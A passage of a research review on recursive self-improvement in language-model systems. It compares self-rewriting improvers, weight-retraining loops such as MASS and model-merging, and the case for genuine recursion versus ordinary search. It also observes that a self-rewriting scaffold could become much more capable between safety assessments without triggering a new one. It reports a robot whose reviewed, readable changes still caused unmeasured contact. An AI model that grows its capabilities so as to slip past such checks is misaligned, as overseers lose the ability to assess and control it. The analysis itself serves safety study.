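The Self-Taught Optimizer provides early evidence that the model matters. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. With both models, average performance fell over the rounds, though more slowly with Mixtral.

GPT-3.5's improvers sometimes damaged their own code, and some of its runs got stuck on an improver that returned its starting program unchanged. Mixtral was bad at improving parity programs, but its changes to the improver did less damage than GPT-3.5's. Most were small, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or storing results, and they rarely helped.

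Repeated rounds magnify differences between models. Suppose an improver selects perfectly among six proposals, and each proposal from a weak model has a 10% chance of being at least as good as the current improver. At least one is good enough 47% of the time, so the chance of four rounds without a decline is about 5%. If a stronger model's proposals each have a 40% chance, the figures are 95% for one round and 83% for four. Real selection is noisy, which makes both models do worse. An improver that always kept the current version as a candidate would prevent many of these declines, so the results partly reflect the design of the seed. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that better scaffolds and larger budgets might overcome some of the weaker models' limitations.

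The experiment also used each model to write both the improvers and the parity programs, so a low score could mean that the model wrote a bad improver or that it wrote bad parity programs for a good improver.

Newer experiments suggest that a loop needs a reasonably capable model, but they don't suggest that gains keep growing as models get stronger. *Audit the Scaffold* describes a study by Hui Xue and Fan Yang (2026) in which a model designed its own improvement process while it ran. This approach outperformed two more structured methods with a strong model but did worse than both with a medium-strength one. For the six leading models in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, first-term gains on Terminal-Bench ranged from 5.6 to 9.2 points. Among small models, size did not reliably predict whether POLARIS worked.

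A stronger model may also make more of its progress early in the search. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in three search programs. Claude ranked higher in all three, mainly because its early proposals were better. In two of them, gpt-oss-120b found more improvements late in the search, and the gap between the models was smaller on tasks that rewarded gradual refinement. These programs didn't rewrite themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how the choice of model affects recursion.

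### Retraining the model that writes the improvements

Changing a model's weights can raise its ability, which stays constant in the other systems. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, trained a model to write better algorithms for improving models. The algorithms use model merging, which combines the weights of several models trained from the same original. If M₀ is the original model and C is a version trained further, C − M₀ is the change in weights from that training. Each algorithm combines several of these differences into one and adds the result to M₀.

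A copy of M₀, a model with about 7 billion parameters, wrote the algorithms as Python code. It wrote 3,000 algorithms in each of three rounds, and typically 100 to 300 of them ran. The researchers scored the merged models on mathematics problems, then trained the algorithm-writing model to prefer the top 3% of its algorithms to the bottom 10%. The table shows the test scores of the best merged model from each round.

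| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 0.5% |
| Best from round 1 | 75.8% | 7.0% |
| Best from round 2 | 76.0% | 7.5% |
| Best from round 3 | 76.1% | 8.5% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, before the algorithm writer had any training. The later gain of 0.3 points on GSM8K is well within the margin of error for 1,220 questions. The gain on MATH is clearer, and the share of high-scoring algorithms rose on both tests.

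Because the algorithms from every round start from M₀, this comes close to a swap test of the algorithm writer. However, Ishibashi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.2 in the first round to 0.85 in the third, which could by itself make the code more reliable. The loop is also only partly closed, because the merged models, which are better at mathematics, never write the next algorithms.

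*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MASS, a method in which the retrained model takes over every role. MASS alternates between two stages. In the first, the weights stay fixed while a model, Qwen3.6-27B, searches for a good workflow, which is a text that divides a research task among several copies of the model and specifies what each should report. The model carries out the workflow, compares the result with its best so far, and writes a revised workflow.

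In the second stage, the model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results. The researchers train it on the highest-ranked attempts, but leave the workflow out of the main prompt so that the model learns to organize the work without being told. The retrained model then begins a new search.

Lee and colleagues compared the original model (generation 0) and the retrained model (generation 1) as optimizers by having generation 0 carry out the workflows from both. Outside judges preferred the results of generation 1's workflows in 64% of comparisons. This is good evidence that retraining improved the workflow search, even though the training examples covered only carrying out tasks.

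The result has two limits. Eight of the 12 tasks in the comparison had also supplied training data, so generation 1 may have learned something specific to them. Generation 1 had also tested and judged its own workflows while searching, so the 64% reflects its skill in all three roles. The model did become a better judge, with its agreement with the outside judges rising from 73% to 91% after the first round of training and to 93% after the second. A fixed model can improve its judgements only through better prompts and tests.

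Much of what the training added may have been a habit of dividing work among copies of the model, since generation 0 could already coordinate a team when given a page of general instructions to do so. Without being told to, generation 0 divided work this way in only 1 of 110 attempts, compared with 48 for generation 1 and 87 for generation 2. Judges preferred generation 1's work to generation 0's 62.4% of the time with ordinary prompts, but 53.5% of the time when both received the instructions.

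### What a weight update costs

The first round of training in MASS took about 19 hours on six powerful graphics processors, not counting the search for workflows, the collection of examples or the evaluation. Training may also have weakened other skills. After two rounds, scores fell from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Verified, though both drops are small and could be due to chance.

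Ren and colleagues' survey describes weight updates as slower but more stable, with benefits that spread across tasks, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. Someone can delete a single rule from the robot's list, but restoring a retrained model's old weights to remove one habit also removes everything else the training added. MASS also makes the change harder to read, because its workflows are plain text but the finished model stores the behaviour in its weights.

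Readable changes can still be unsafe. In Yang and Xu's experiment, the robot touched the table in seven held-out episodes, each time while using an improved list. The tools reported the position of the finger's tip, but the contact came from a part of the finger 12 millimetres below it, which no tool measured. A reviewer could therefore check every line of the list against the robot's measurements and still miss the danger.

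Someone also has to review the changes a scaffold makes to itself. *Audit the Scaffold* notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly tie new assessments to training. A scaffold that rewrites itself between assessments could become considerably more capable without triggering a new one.

### Ordinary search or genuine recursion?

Systems with a fixed model can be seen as ordinary search. People write the first improver and the scoring function, the model proposes programs, and the run explores the ones it can reach. On this view, including the improver among those programs does not change how good the results can get.

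Programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure can also be seen as genuine recursion over one part of the system. Each round produces the program that runs the next, and if that program searches better, later rounds benefit even though the model's weights stay the same. The main reason to take this view seriously is that code can extend what the model can do, for example by checking work that the model can't evaluate.

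Both views can accommodate a run that finds one better improver and then levels off. The first treats this as a successful search for a search method, and the second as recursion that ran out of room. They make different predictions about some other observations:

| Experiment | Prediction if rewriting only adds search | Prediction if rewriting improves the improver | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
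| Spend the whole budget on a fixed improver | It does as well as the changing one | It falls behind | Dream-RSI's changing version did better |
| Run earlier and later improvers on the same ordinary programs | They tie | The later one wins | AIDE²'s later agents won |
| Run earlier and later improvers on the same improver | They tie | The later one wins | AIDE²'s later agent tied with a human-built agent, but nobody ran the starting agent |
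| Give each scaffold many attempts at every task | They eventually solve the same tasks | A later scaffold may solve tasks that the earlier one never does | No controlled test |

The results in the first two rows count against the view that rewriting only adds more search. They don't show that a system has exceeded a fixed limit, because a better improver might only reach the same programs sooner. MASS provides slight evidence for this possibility. During one search with fixed weights, a stronger optimizer found successful workflows much earlier, but the original model eventually found them for 11 of the 12 tasks.

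The last row would distinguish solving tasks faster from solving more of them. *Audit the Scaffold* proposes an experiment for this but doesn't run it. One fixed model would attempt the same tasks with four scaffolds. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Researchers would measure the share of tasks each scaffold solves at least once in k attempts, raising k until that share levels off.

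If all four curves level off at the same height, the scaffolds affect only how quickly the model finds its solutions. If the curves for the richer scaffolds level off higher, those scaffolds extend what the fixed model can reach within that budget. The fourth scaffold is the most relevant to recursion, because only its curve could level off and then rise again during a run, after the model writes a tool that makes new solutions possible.
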